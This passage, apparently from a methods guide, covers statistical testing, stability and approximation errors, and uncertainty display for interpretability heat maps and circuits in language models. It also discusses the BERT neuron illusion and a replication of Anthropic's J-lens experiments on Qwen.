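**Cluster-based permutation** looks for patches instead of single cells. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, demonstrate it on magnetic recordings from one person who listened to sentences with sensible or absurd endings, such as climbers reaching the top of the tulip. Applied to a heat map, the steps are:

1. Express each cell's average difference in standard errors.
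2. Keep only cells beyond some threshold, such as 2.
3. Join neighbouring cells with the same sign into clusters.
4. Add up the values in each cluster.
5. Compare each total with the largest cluster total from each of several thousand shuffled maps.

Real effects often cover several neighbouring cells, so the cluster-based test can detect broad, faint patches that the other methods miss. In a small comparison on these recordings, Maris and Oostenveld needed about 30% as many trials with cluster-based statistics as with the other statistics they tried.

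Besides independence and exchangeability, the author needs a sensible definition of neighbouring cells. Layer 17 is next to layer 18 in the model, but the rows for *spider* and *silk* are adjacent only because the author put them together. Adjacent token roles may not be true neighbours either, because the columns for the last subject token and the next token may represent very different steps. For most maps it's safest to join cells only across layers within a column.

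The cluster test rejects the hypothesis that the two sets of prompts behave identically everywhere. A significant cluster therefore shows that they differ somewhere, but it doesn't establish the exact layer or that each cell in the cluster is significant. Maris and Oostenveld accept this limit because one source in the brain affects all the sensors, so they see little sense in asking about a single sensor. Their argument is weaker for causal tracing, where the purpose is often to identify which layers matter.

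When Groppe and colleagues used a threshold of 2.36, the cluster test merged two separate brain responses into one cluster that lasted over half a second. It also missed a smaller patch in which some values exceeded 8. With a stricter threshold, the test found four clusters, including the patch it had missed. In a fact-recall map, the same test might overlook a sharp peak in a few layers, and the result would depend on a threshold that the author can choose freely.

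| Method | Assumptions | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Each cell's test is valid on its own | This cell differs from the baseline |
| Maximum statistic | Independent pairs, exchangeable labels | This cell differs from the baseline |
| Cluster-based | The same, plus a definition of neighbours | The maps differ somewhere |

Exploratory work can use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is meant to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the cells that pass instead of avoiding them altogether. On the data from Groppe and colleagues, the most common version lowered the threshold from 8.73 to 3.00. If 40 cells pass, the author should expect up to two to be false positives but won't know which ones.

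None of these tests measures whether an effect is large enough to matter. With 1,000 independent prompts and a spread of 0.05, a mean of 0.007 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 288 cells.

### How much findings vary in practice

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard provide the most direct evidence on how much interpretability results depend on the prompts. They studied circuits instead of heat maps, but they also averaged causal effects over prompts, then kept the largest averages to form each circuit.

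Méloux and colleagues used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the Mary and John task, the task about years, and choosing a singular or plural verb. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the answer, without running a separate experiment for each one. It starts with the 30 highest-scoring connections and adds more until they form a path from input to output.

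They repeated this procedure on many versions of the data and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 14. They also measured how often each circuit's prediction differed from the full model's.

| How they varied the data | Average overlap | Coefficient of variation of the overlap | Average disagreement with the full model |
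|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of one dataset | 0.561 | 0.335 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.132 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.131 | 15% |

The paraphrase row is not directly comparable with the other two because it averages five combinations of model and task instead of eight. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model more than 70% of the time. On the same five combinations, bootstrap samples have an overlap of 0.43 and a disagreement of 38%, while new datasets have an overlap of 0.75 and a disagreement of 16%. With this correction, paraphrasing has almost no advantage over new datasets in accuracy, but the gap between both of them and the bootstrap becomes wider.

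The averages also include a perfect overlap of 1.00 for GPT-2 small on the verb task. This is less impressive than it looks, because the standard method's circuit for that model and task had only one connection.

Part of the variation between prompts comes from how the effects are computed. In GPT-2 small, the coefficient of variation across prompts was near 0.5 for exact effects but often above 1 for the gradient approximation. The approximation generally reduced both the mean and the spread, but it reduced the mean proportionally more. To estimate an average effect to within 10%, an author would need about 96 independent prompts with exact effects and often more than 384 with the approximation.

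The paper isn't consistent about which task the exact effects cover. It's the task with Mary and John in the main text, but the task about years in the caption of the main figure. A figure in the appendix shows the Mary and John task, and the discussion of limitations mentions both. The simplest explanation is that the researchers analysed both tasks and put one in the main paper. Either way, the coefficient of 0.5 is for connections in one small model on very regular prompts. The cells of a heat map could vary more or less, so an author should calculate the coefficient from a pilot sample.

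### Why bootstrap samples gave a lower overlap

Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did. Duplicate prompts are one possible cause. A bootstrap sample of 1,000 prompts contains only about 632 different prompts, some of which appear three or four times.

For an average, though, duplicates don't add variation. If the spread is $\sigma$, the means of bootstrap samples vary around the original mean with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The means of new datasets of the same size vary around the population mean by about the same amount, which is why the bootstrap works. Since the circuits came from ranking aggregated scores, duplication should change the ranking about as much as new data would. Duplication could still matter for rules that are sensitive to repeated values, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

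The results for individual models suggest another explanation. This is how often the circuits disagreed with the full model on the task with Mary and John:

| Model | Original dataset | Bootstrap samples | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 69% | 69% | 22% |

The Llama circuits were already poor on the original dataset. That dataset came from one earlier paper and the code for generating new ones came from another, so the original and new datasets may contain different kinds of prompt. If so, that difference explains part of the gap in overlap.

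This can't be the whole explanation either. On the task about years, the disagreement was similar for bootstrap samples and new datasets, but the overlap was still lower for bootstrap samples. In the base Llama model it was 0.42 for bootstrap samples and 0.74 for new datasets, and in the instruction-trained model it was 0.33 and 0.51. If the generated datasets were larger than the original, that would also raise the overlap.

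Finding circuits on random halves of a dataset could settle the question of duplicates. Halves drawn without replacement contain no duplicates, but their means vary around the full dataset's mean by the same $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ as the means of bootstrap samples. If circuits from these halves also overlapped by about 0.56, duplicates would not be the cause. Bootstrapping one of the newly generated datasets would then show whether the source of the prompts matters.

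### Settings and the 0.8 threshold

Changing the analysis could alter the circuits even more than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the approximation, the way of combining scores and the type of corruption. On the task about years, the overlap between each resulting circuit and the task's median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, but six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model at almost the same rate, 19% or 20%. Very different sets of connections could perform the task about equally well, as in the work by Makou and colleagues on copying.

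The researchers also replaced the usual corruption in GPT-2 small with random noise of increasing strength. Moderate noise, at a strength of about 0.2, best exposed unstable circuits without making them much less accurate. Above 0.5, the circuits became more stable but performed badly, so stability across resamples does not guarantee accuracy.

They recommend that researchers report the overlap under bootstrap resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a threshold for stability. The threshold is hard to apply across tasks because overlap depends on circuit size. If two circuits of 30 connections each have one connection that the other lacks, their overlap is 29/31, or 0.94. The same difference between two circuits of six connections gives an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the threshold. Some of the Llama circuits had only six or seven connections.

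The study covers one family of methods, three simple tasks and models of about a billion parameters or fewer. It also tested each circuit on the data used to find it, so it doesn't show how well the circuits would work on unseen prompts. The overlap of 0.56 doesn't estimate how much an averaged heat map would change, because a tiny change in score can move a connection from rank 31 to rank 30, and so a circuit can change a lot when the averages barely do.

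Naming the darkest cell in a heat map is an all-or-nothing choice. Researchers can test it by finding the darkest cell again in every bootstrap sample. If the peak is at layer 17 in 61% of samples and at layer 16 or 18 in another 35%, the data supports saying that the peak is around layer 17, but not that it is exactly there.

### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

A standard error covers only variation due to sampling, so it can't reveal an error that shifts every value in the same direction.

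Gradient approximations can cause errors of this kind. Exact activation patching, of which causal tracing is one form, replaces an activation $a$ with $a+\delta$, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in some score $M$. Attribution patching, the fast alternative, calculates how steeply $M$ rises at $a$ and assumes that it keeps rising at that rate:

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a) \qquad\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

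Suppose that restoring a fraction $t$ of the activation gives a score of $0.10+0.10t+0.25t^2$. The initial slope is 0.10, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.10. Restoring the whole activation raises the score from 0.10 to 0.45, an effect of 0.35. If the estimates averaged 0.10 over 1,000 independent prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from 0.097 to 0.103, far below the true effect.

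*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits such errors into a part due to curvature, $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, and a smaller remainder. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. In the invented example, curvature accounts for all of the missing 0.25.

Most of the relevant curvature comes from the layers after the altered component. In three families of models, the curvature from these later layers was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

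Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score: the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The invented example has a score of 2.5. Zhang and Wang calculate the quick estimate for every component and correct only those with high scores. Calculating the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The score can still miss errors when the remainder is large.

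An author can fill every cell of a heat map with attribution patching, then run the exact intervention on a random subset of the prompts for the cells that the claim depends on. Reporting both values for those cells shows the approximation error.

The choice of metric can also change the map. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and a restoration always adds 2 to the right answer's lead in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). If the lead goes from −4 to −2, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.12. If it goes from −1 to 1, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. A map of log-odds would show the same effect on both prompts, but a map of probabilities would show an effect more than four times as large on the second. Averaging probabilities over many prompts would therefore give more weight to prompts where the model was less confident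 than averaging log-odds would.

Changing the corruption also changes what the map measures. Adding noise to "The Space Needle" removes the subject, while replacing it with the name of another building gives the model a different subject to recall. The two maps can differ even with unlimited prompts, and both can be correct. Widening the error bars to cover both would confuse uncertainty about one quantity with the difference between two quantities. It's clearer to choose the main metric and corruption in advance, give each alternative its own map and interval, and report whether the darkest region stays in the same place.

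## Drawing the map and writing its caption

If an author calculates a mean, a spread and a standard error for each cell of a 288-cell map, there are 864 numbers to report, and an ordinary heat map shows only the 288 means. It has no room for the error bars a line chart would use, because its axes show position and layer and its colour shows the mean. The author has to show uncertainty with another visual feature, such as opacity, or in a second figure.

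Authors often leave uncertainty out of their figures. *Data Visualization in the Neurosciences* (Allen, Erhardt and Calhoun, 2012) examined 1,451 figures from six neuroscience journals. Of the figures that plotted a quantity against two variables, as a heat map does, only 20% indicated any uncertainty and only 43% labelled the quantity. The articles date from 2010 and are unrelated to language models, but brain images pose the same drawing problem, so the designs carry over fairly well.

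### Five designs

| Design | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Companion map of the spread | How much each cell varies from prompt to prompt | Whether the variation comes from outliers or from distinct groups |
| Opacity with contours | Which averages are well established, and how large they are | How much prompts differ, if opacity represents a test statistic |
| Hatching | Which cells fail a stated criterion | How narrowly they fail |
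| Line plots with bands | Values, spread and standard error for a few rows | Every other row |
| Grid of random single-prompt maps | Whole patterns on real prompts | Patterns too rare for a small sample |

A companion map can show the standard deviation in colour, using the same rows and columns as the main map. It is easy to make, but readers have to look back and forth between two panels. It can also look like a copy of the main map, because cells with large average effects tend to vary more. If the standard deviation is about half the mean everywhere, readers can see almost nothing new in the second panel. A companion map of prevalence is usually easier to interpret.

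The design with opacity and contours comes from Allen and colleagues. They redrew the results of a brain-imaging experiment in which 28 people listened to standard tones and unexpected sounds. The conventional figure coloured only the places where the difference between the two responses was statistically significant. In the new version, hue represented the size and direction of the difference. Opacity represented the t statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, and places with a t statistic of 5 or more were fully opaque. Contour lines marked the places where the difference was significant.

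Some spots that had looked isolated turned out to be the peaks of larger active regions that mostly fell below the threshold. The new figure also showed regions that responded less to the unexpected sounds than to the standard tones. Blanking out everything below a threshold also lets an author pick whichever threshold leaves a tidy picture. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on brain images, argues for the same remedy and adds that hiding weaker results biases later attempts to combine studies.

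With language models, the t statistic is a poor choice for opacity because researchers can easily add prompts. With 1,000 prompts, even a cell with a mean of 0.02 and a spread of 0.105 would be fully opaque. The mixed cell from the section on averaging, where only 33% of prompts had an effect, would be fully opaque too. If the author wants opacity to represent agreement between prompts, it should depend on prevalence.

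Basing opacity on the t statistic also makes a well-measured effect near zero look like a poorly measured one. A mean of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.001 and a mean of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10 both have a t statistic of 1, so their cells would be equally faint. Yet the first effect is almost certainly tiny, while the second could be anything from −0.10 to 0.30.

Hatching marks cells that fail some criterion, such as having an interval that excludes zero, with thin diagonal lines that leave the colour visible. Its drawback is that practically identical cells can look different, since a cell 1.9 standard errors from zero gets hatching and one at 2.0 doesn't. Hatching suits simple facts about the data better, such as which columns are based on fewer than 100 prompts.

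A line plot can show a few important rows more precisely than shading. Allen and colleagues note that people judge position along an axis more easily than colour, and a line plot has room for two bands. If the columns are token roles, separate points with vertical bars are better than a continuous line, because there is nothing between "last subject token" and "first subsequent token". As with keywords, the author should choose the rows in advance or by using other prompts.

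A grid of small maps from, say, twelve randomly drawn prompts is the only one of these designs that shows whether the early and late sites in a causal trace occur on the same prompt. It also shows how messy a typical map is. But a pattern that occurs on 10% of prompts has a 28% chance of being absent from all twelve, and maps that small leave little room for the words of each prompt, so the grid works best beside an averaged map.

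### What people saw in a reader test

A heat map can show uncertainty with a separate visual feature, such as opacity. Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018), in *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, argue that such maps can be hard to interpret because the second feature interferes with the first. Their alternative uses many distinct colours where uncertainty is low and fewer where it is high. A palette might have eight colours for well-measured cells, four for less certain ones and a single grey for the least certain, so that readers don't see differences the data doesn't support. In a crowdsourced experiment, people gave uncertainty more weight in their decisions with these palettes than with ordinary two-feature maps.

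*The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), a review of the field, points out that what the palette hides depends on the level of uncertainty at which its colours start to merge. This is a problem for exploratory work, because to hide a false pattern reliably, the map's author would need to know in advance which pattern to hide.

Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested this by adapting the tests for colour blindness in which coloured dots form a number. Each plate had about 1,000 dots, a fifth of which formed a digit. Every dot had an uncertain value, like a region on a map. The researchers used five levels of difference between the digit and the background, starting at zero, and five levels of uncertainty. They drew every combination in five map designs, making 125 plates. They recruited 137 people online, who looked at every plate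 and either picked a digit or answered that they saw none.

The aim was a design that would show the digit when, and only when, a statistical test would detect the difference.

| Design | How the map represents uncertainty | Effect of more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | It doesn't | Almost none |
| Two-feature map | Less saturated colours | Almost none |
| Value-suppressing palette | Fewer distinct colours | Hid the digit mainly at the highest level |
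| Pixel map | Each dot divided into small squares, coloured by random draws from its possible values | Hid the digit gradually |
| Transparency map | The same kind of draws, overlaid and blended into one colour | Hid the digit gradually |

At the highest level of uncertainty, the value-suppressing palette hid even large differences that a statistical test would have detected. The pixel and transparency maps roughly matched the tests. On plates where digit and background didn't differ, people reported a digit about 3% of the time.

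This is good evidence that fading the colours of uncertain cells doesn't stop people from seeing a false pattern. It doesn't show that fading is useless, because nobody had to judge how uncertain a particular dot was. The plates had no legend, and all the dots on a plate were equally uncertain, whereas the cells of a heat map differ. The experiment also left out the design by Allen and colleagues. Of the five designs, the two-feature map is the closest to theirs, although the transparency map has a similar name. The contour lines in Allen and colleagues' design might help, but that would need a separate test.

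An author can easily adapt the pixel map by dividing each cell into 16 small squares and colouring each square by the cell's value on a randomly drawn prompt. In the mixed cell, about five squares would be dark and eleven blank, so readers would see that the average describes neither group. The blended version would turn the cell back into one pale shade, and Mason and colleagues warn that blended colours may not match any colour on the legend.

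### Naming the kind of uncertainty

The squares could show bootstrap means instead of single prompts. With 1,000 prompts, all 16 squares would be nearly the same shade, because the mean is estimated precisely even though results vary from prompt to prompt. Both versions are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

In their checklist, Allen and colleagues recommend standard deviations or prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain new observations) for describing variability in a population, and standard errors or confidence intervals for inferences about an estimated quantity. Among the simpler graphs in the survey that had error bars or similar marks, authors left the marks undefined in nearly 30%.

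The confusion gets worse as the sample grows. Take a cell with a mean of 0.20 and a spread of 0.105, and assume that the values follow a bell curve:

| Prompts | 95% interval for the mean | Share of prompts inside that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.179 to 0.221 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.193 to 0.207 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.198 to 0.202 | 2% |

The range that contains 95% of prompts is about −0.01 to 0.41 in every row. A reader who mistook the interval in the second row for this range would think that almost every prompt has an effect of about 0.20, when only one in twenty falls within that interval.

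Comparisons have the same problem. If the baseline has a mean of 0.17 and the same spread, a randomly chosen main prompt will have a larger effect than a randomly chosen baseline prompt only 58% of the time. Yet with 1,000 prompts each, the two 95% intervals are far apart, which suggests a clear separation.

Readers can tell whether a companion map shows the spread or the standard error only from its label. When every cell covers the same number of independent prompts, each standard error is the spread divided by the same constant, so the two maps look identical except for the numbers on the colour bar. With 1,000 prompts, those numbers differ by a factor of about 32.

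The simplest solution is to show both the uncertainty of the mean and the spread across prompts. On a line plot, a dark inner band can show the 95% interval for the mean and a light outer band the middle 90% of prompts, each labeled directly. Percentiles are better than the mean plus or minus a standard deviation for the outer band, because effects are often skewed. For a heat map, the author can show the spread in a second panel and give the largest standard error in a sentence.

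### Colour scales that change the message

Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fit each panel. If the main map peaks at 0.40 and the baseline map at 0.04, the two peaks will look equally dark, and the baseline will seem to show the same mechanism. Panels that readers will compare need a shared scale. If the baseline then looks blank, a version with its own scale can go in an appendix.

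Clipping gives every value beyond some limit the same colour. On a scale that ends at 0.10, cells at 0.12 and 0.60 look alike, so a sharp peak can look like a broad plateau. Some measures easily exceed what looks like a natural limit. When Abdelsalam and colleagues copied activations between versions of their code, the median best recovery score at the changed words was 1.01, where 1 is a complete shift in the model's preference. A colour scale ending at 1 would have clipped at least half of those peaks.

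A colour scale that starts at zero gives −0.30 the same colour as no effect, which hides prompts or cells where the intervention had the opposite effect. Clipping the scale is still reasonable when one extreme cell would otherwise make the rest of the map pale. A pointed end on the colour bar shows that some values lie beyond it, and the caption can give the most extreme value.

On a scale that runs from blue through white to red, readers take white to mean zero, but software may put it halfway between the lowest and highest values. If the effects run from −0.05 to 0.45, white falls at 0.20, and a cell at 0.10 comes out blue, as if restoring the activation had made the answer less likely. The author should fix white at zero and set the scale's two limits equally far from zero.

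For keyword maps, the choice between rank and score matters at least as much. On a linear scale from rank 1 to rank 50,000, rank 1,000 is 2% of the way along, so it looks almost the same as rank 1. On a logarithmic scale, rank 25 is 30% of the way along and rank 1,000 is 64%. The linear scale makes a keyword seem present in many cells where it is far down the list.

Switching from rank to probability can reverse the order of two cells. The word *spider* might rank first at one position with a probability of 0.03, because no word stands out there, and second at another position with a probability of 0.45. A rank map would be darker at the first position, and a probability map would be darker at the second. Both maps are correct, but the colour bar has to name the quantity, and "strength" or "activation" could mean either one.

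### What belongs in the caption

Readers often look at the figures before the text, and figures travel into talks and posts without it. A caption for a heat map should therefore cover seven things:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Population | The kind of prompt the result applies to, and any filter, such as "answered correctly" |
| Number of prompts | The count after filtering, with the number of templates and any columns that have fewer prompts |
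| Selection procedure | How the author chose the prompts, keywords, layers and positions |
| Alignment | What the columns represent, and how cells combine several tokens |
| Metric | The quantity that colour represents, its units and any clipping |
| Baseline | What the comparison map shows, or that there is none |
| Meaning of the band | Spread between prompts or uncertainty of the mean, and the level |

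The single-prompt heat map by Abdelsalam and colleagues nearly meets several of these criteria. Its caption identifies the model, the pair of code snippets (number 001) and the direction in which the researchers copied activations. It also names the metric, a recovery score, though readers need the methods section to learn what a score of 1 means. Its weakness is that it calls the example "representative" without saying how the researchers chose it. The low number suggests that they took the first pair in the file, which would be better than searching for the clearest map, but the caption should give the rule.

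The caption should also describe the population. The researchers built 45 sets of snippets and required each conflicting pair to mislead at least one of the four models, so the result applies to confusing code, not to all code with a misleading comment. Their supporting count of 720 runs matches 45 sets times two kinds of conflict, four models and two copying directions, so each set contributes 16 related runs. The caption could also read "pair 001, the first in the dataset", if that is how they chose it, and add that the median run had one important intermediate token. The median would help their case, since they also single out just one token between the changed word and the end of the prompt.

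*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) examines how Qwen3-1.7B chooses a pronoun after sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is likely, and a version with "her bike", where it isn't. Several panels show how much each token attends to earlier ones in particular attention heads. One of these panels shows the mean over all the sentences with a plural pair, but the paper mentions this only in the text and not in the caption, so a reader could think the panel shows a single sentence.

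The caption also omits the number of prompts. Dang and colleagues generated 300 sentences of each kind and kept the plural ones for which the model predicted a plural pronoun, so readers need to know how many sentences remained. The sentences are easy to align because they are all the same length and every person or object is one token. The panels for the "bike" sentences are a well-matched baseline.

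Brown marks the sentences with a plural pair and blue marks the others, which makes it hard to compare how dark two cells are. In another panel of the same figure, brown instead means that an intervention made the plural pronoun less likely.

No panel shows the spread across sentences, which matters because the average attention to "Mary" and to "sister" could come from different sentences, as with the early and late sites in causal tracing. That wouldn't fit the idea that the head gathers both members of a plural. An appendix has a scatter plot of the difference in attention between the two words against the difference in probability between the pronouns. If the model attended to only one of the two words in each sentence, the plural sentences would form two separate groups in that plot. Mentioning the plot in the caption would let readers check this.

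### Rewriting a caption that claims too much

Here is an invented caption for an averaged causal trace with a line plot beside it:

> **The model recalls facts in its middle layers.** The figure shows the causal effect by layer and token, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The effect is highly significant. Shading shows the error.

It has a number of prompts and little else. With invented details filled in, it could become:

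> **On average, restoring middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token raises the original answer's probability most.** Colour shows the mean rise in that probability when we restore ten neighbouring layers in one 48-layer model. We drew 1,000 prompts at random from 3,400 factual sentences, written from 100 templates, that the model completes correctly. Each column is a token role, and we average over the tokens in that role within each prompt. Only 410 prompts have middle subject tokens. The right-hand map shows 1,000 sentences that don't ask for a fact, on the same colour scale. The line plot shows the last subject token, which we chose using 200 other prompts. The dark band is the 95% interval for the mean, calculated by resampling whole templates, and the light band covers the middle 90% of prompts. The mean peaks at 0.07, and 380 of the 1,000 prompts reach 0.05 there, a threshold we set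 in advance.

The new heading describes the experiment instead of interpreting it. "Recalls" may be right, but the argument for it belongs in the discussion section. The count also replaces "highly significant" with information readers can use. The effect at the peak doesn't reach the threshold on 62% of the prompts, and the first caption gave readers no reason to suspect that.

The new caption is roughly 150 words, which may be too long for some journals. If so, details of the templates and the averaging can move to the methods section, but the population, the selection procedure and the meaning of the bands should stay in the caption. Some of the other information can go on the figure itself, where Allen and colleagues recommend putting anything readers need to understand the figure. For example, "410 prompts" can go above the thin column and "middle 90% of prompts" beside the light band.

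## Testing the pattern on new prompts and other models

The rewritten caption describes 1,000 prompts drawn from 3,400 factual sentences that one 48-layer model completes correctly. Even a narrow confidence interval from this sample gives no information about other kinds of question or other models, because the author didn't sample from them.

Suppose a pattern appears on 80% of prompts of the sampled kind, and that this kind makes up 10% of all the prompts the author wants to make a claim about. With $\pi$ for the sampled prevalence and $w$ for the share, the prevalence in the wider population is somewhere in the range

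$$w\pi \;\le\; \pi_{\text{wide}} \;\le\; w\pi + (1-w)$$

If a pattern appears in 80% of prompts of the tested kind, and that kind makes up 10% of all prompts, the pattern could appear in anywhere from 8% to 98% of all prompts. Testing a million more prompts of the same kind would make the 80% more precise but barely change this range. Only testing prompts from the other 90% can narrow it.

### Five tests of increasing reach

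| Test | If the pattern holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same family | It wasn't an accident of the prompts used to find it | The first result probably came from chance or selection |
| New wordings | The claim no longer has to name the templates | The claim covers only those templates |
| New task families | The claim can cover several kinds of question | The claim has to name the task |
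| Natural text | The pattern occurs outside the author's own sentences | Something about the constructed prompts may produce it |
| Other models | The claim can cover the models tested | The claim has to name the model |

Passing a later test doesn't make up for skipping an earlier one. For example, running the original prompts through a second model doesn't show whether the pattern holds for new wordings. Changing one thing at a time also helps, because if the pattern fails on new wordings in a new model, either change could be the cause.

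For the first test, as with keywords, the author fixes every choice before making the new maps. It is normal for the pattern to be somewhat weaker on new prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to repair a faulty method of scoring circuits. They tried ten random repairs of each size on each of 100 cases, then used unseen prompts to recheck the ones that worked. The largest repairs worked in 92 cases and still worked on the unseen prompts in all 92. The smallest worked in 72 cases, but still worked on the unseen prompts in only 60.

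New wordings should keep the question but change the sentence, for example by moving the subject to the end. Even paraphrasing a prompt can change the result somewhat, as it did for the circuits Méloux and colleagues found. New task families are harder to define because prompts that look like the same task may be different tasks. In all four of Saynova and colleagues' scenarios, the model has to finish a sentence, yet the averaged maps differ between scenarios.

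Riddles about spiders show how often *spider* ranks highly when the topic is spiders. With a large body of natural text, the author can test the reverse by collecting every place where *spider* ranks highly and reading what the text is about. If half of those places concern websites, the keyword doesn't mean what the riddles suggested.

To compare maps across models, the author needs a rule for matching layers, such as comparing those at the same fraction of each model's depth. A blank map in a second model is hard to interpret unless the author also checks whether the model can answer the questions without writing out its reasoning. If it can't, there may be no intermediate step to find. The author also needs to check whether the lens works on that model in a simple case where the expected result is already known.

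### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives a well-known example of a pattern that failed to generalise. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues wanted to know what individual neurons in BERT's final layer represent. A neuron here is one number in the vector that BERT computes for a sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and, for each neuron they examined, read the ten sentences from a dataset that gave that neuron its highest values.

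The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs, which suggests that the neuron responds to song titles. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

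To see how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-ranked sentences for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions through the vectors also looked meaningful, with patterns in 82% of their sets. The sample was small, with 25 sets for neurons.

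Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- **Each dataset covers a narrow slice of language.** A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from, so the highest values in each dataset belong to very different sentences.
- **BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors.** The sentences at the extreme end of any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the direction itself has no meaning.
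- **People see patterns that aren't there.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Adding more Quora questions would have produced more top sentences about songs and made the wrong interpretation look better supported. Testing on a second dataset exposed the mistake immediately, and the paper recommends using several datasets.

They did find some directions that kept their meaning across datasets. For 915 common tokens, they checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four. If the trends in the four datasets were unrelated, that figure would be about 0.5%, so some of the consistency is probably real.

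A J-lens map avoids part of this problem because the lens defines each keyword's direction in advance, so nobody has to guess a label for it from examples. Interpreting the keyword still raises the problem. *Fake* may indicate a suspected test in safety audits but something different in an article about counterfeit handbags.

Later papers extended the word "illusion" to other errors. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied it to experiments that replace only part of an activation. Such an intervention can change the model's answer through a normally dormant pathway, so its success might not identify what the model ordinarily uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s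 definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the method. Unlike the BERT result, which concerns whether an interpretation holds on other text, this dispute is about whether an intervention identifies the right cause on the prompts tested.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines how simplified versions of a model generalise, and warns that common interpretability methods can mislead in that setting.

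### The J-lens on Qwen

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, and he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They calibrated their lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each because their vectors were unusually large. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* gives the results:

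| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Finding groups of layers with similar lens directions | Similar groups, but less distinct and with more overlap |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
| Multilingual task | Replicated, for both reading and swapping concepts |
| Typo task | Replicated |
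| Association task | Poor scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. The table supports the basic claim that the lens can find concepts inside a second model and that changing those concepts can affect its answers. It supports the details less, since the effects were often weaker and two of the most striking results were missing.

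The association result depends on a judgement made after seeing the scores. The dataset accepted only one correct word for each prompt, which made the task very hard. When the researchers read individual examples, they found that relevant words ranked much higher than others. Their reading is a reasonable defence, but a dataset that accepted several words per prompt, chosen in advance, would be more convincing.

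The measure for reading concepts can also hide failures. The researchers used the harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives most weight to the best ones. If a concept ranks first on one prompt and 10,000th on another, the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}} \approx 2$$

This looks like near-perfect performance on both prompts, but the lens failed on one of them. The share of prompts with the concept in the top 25 would show the failure.

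#### Two-step facts

The researchers tested two-step questions such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first works out *France* and then uses it to find *Paris*, swapping *France* for *China* in the middle layers should lead it to answer "Beijing". At first, this kind of swap seemed to have a weak but real effect on Qwen. The researchers then compared it with swapping *Paris* directly for *Beijing*, which always did better.

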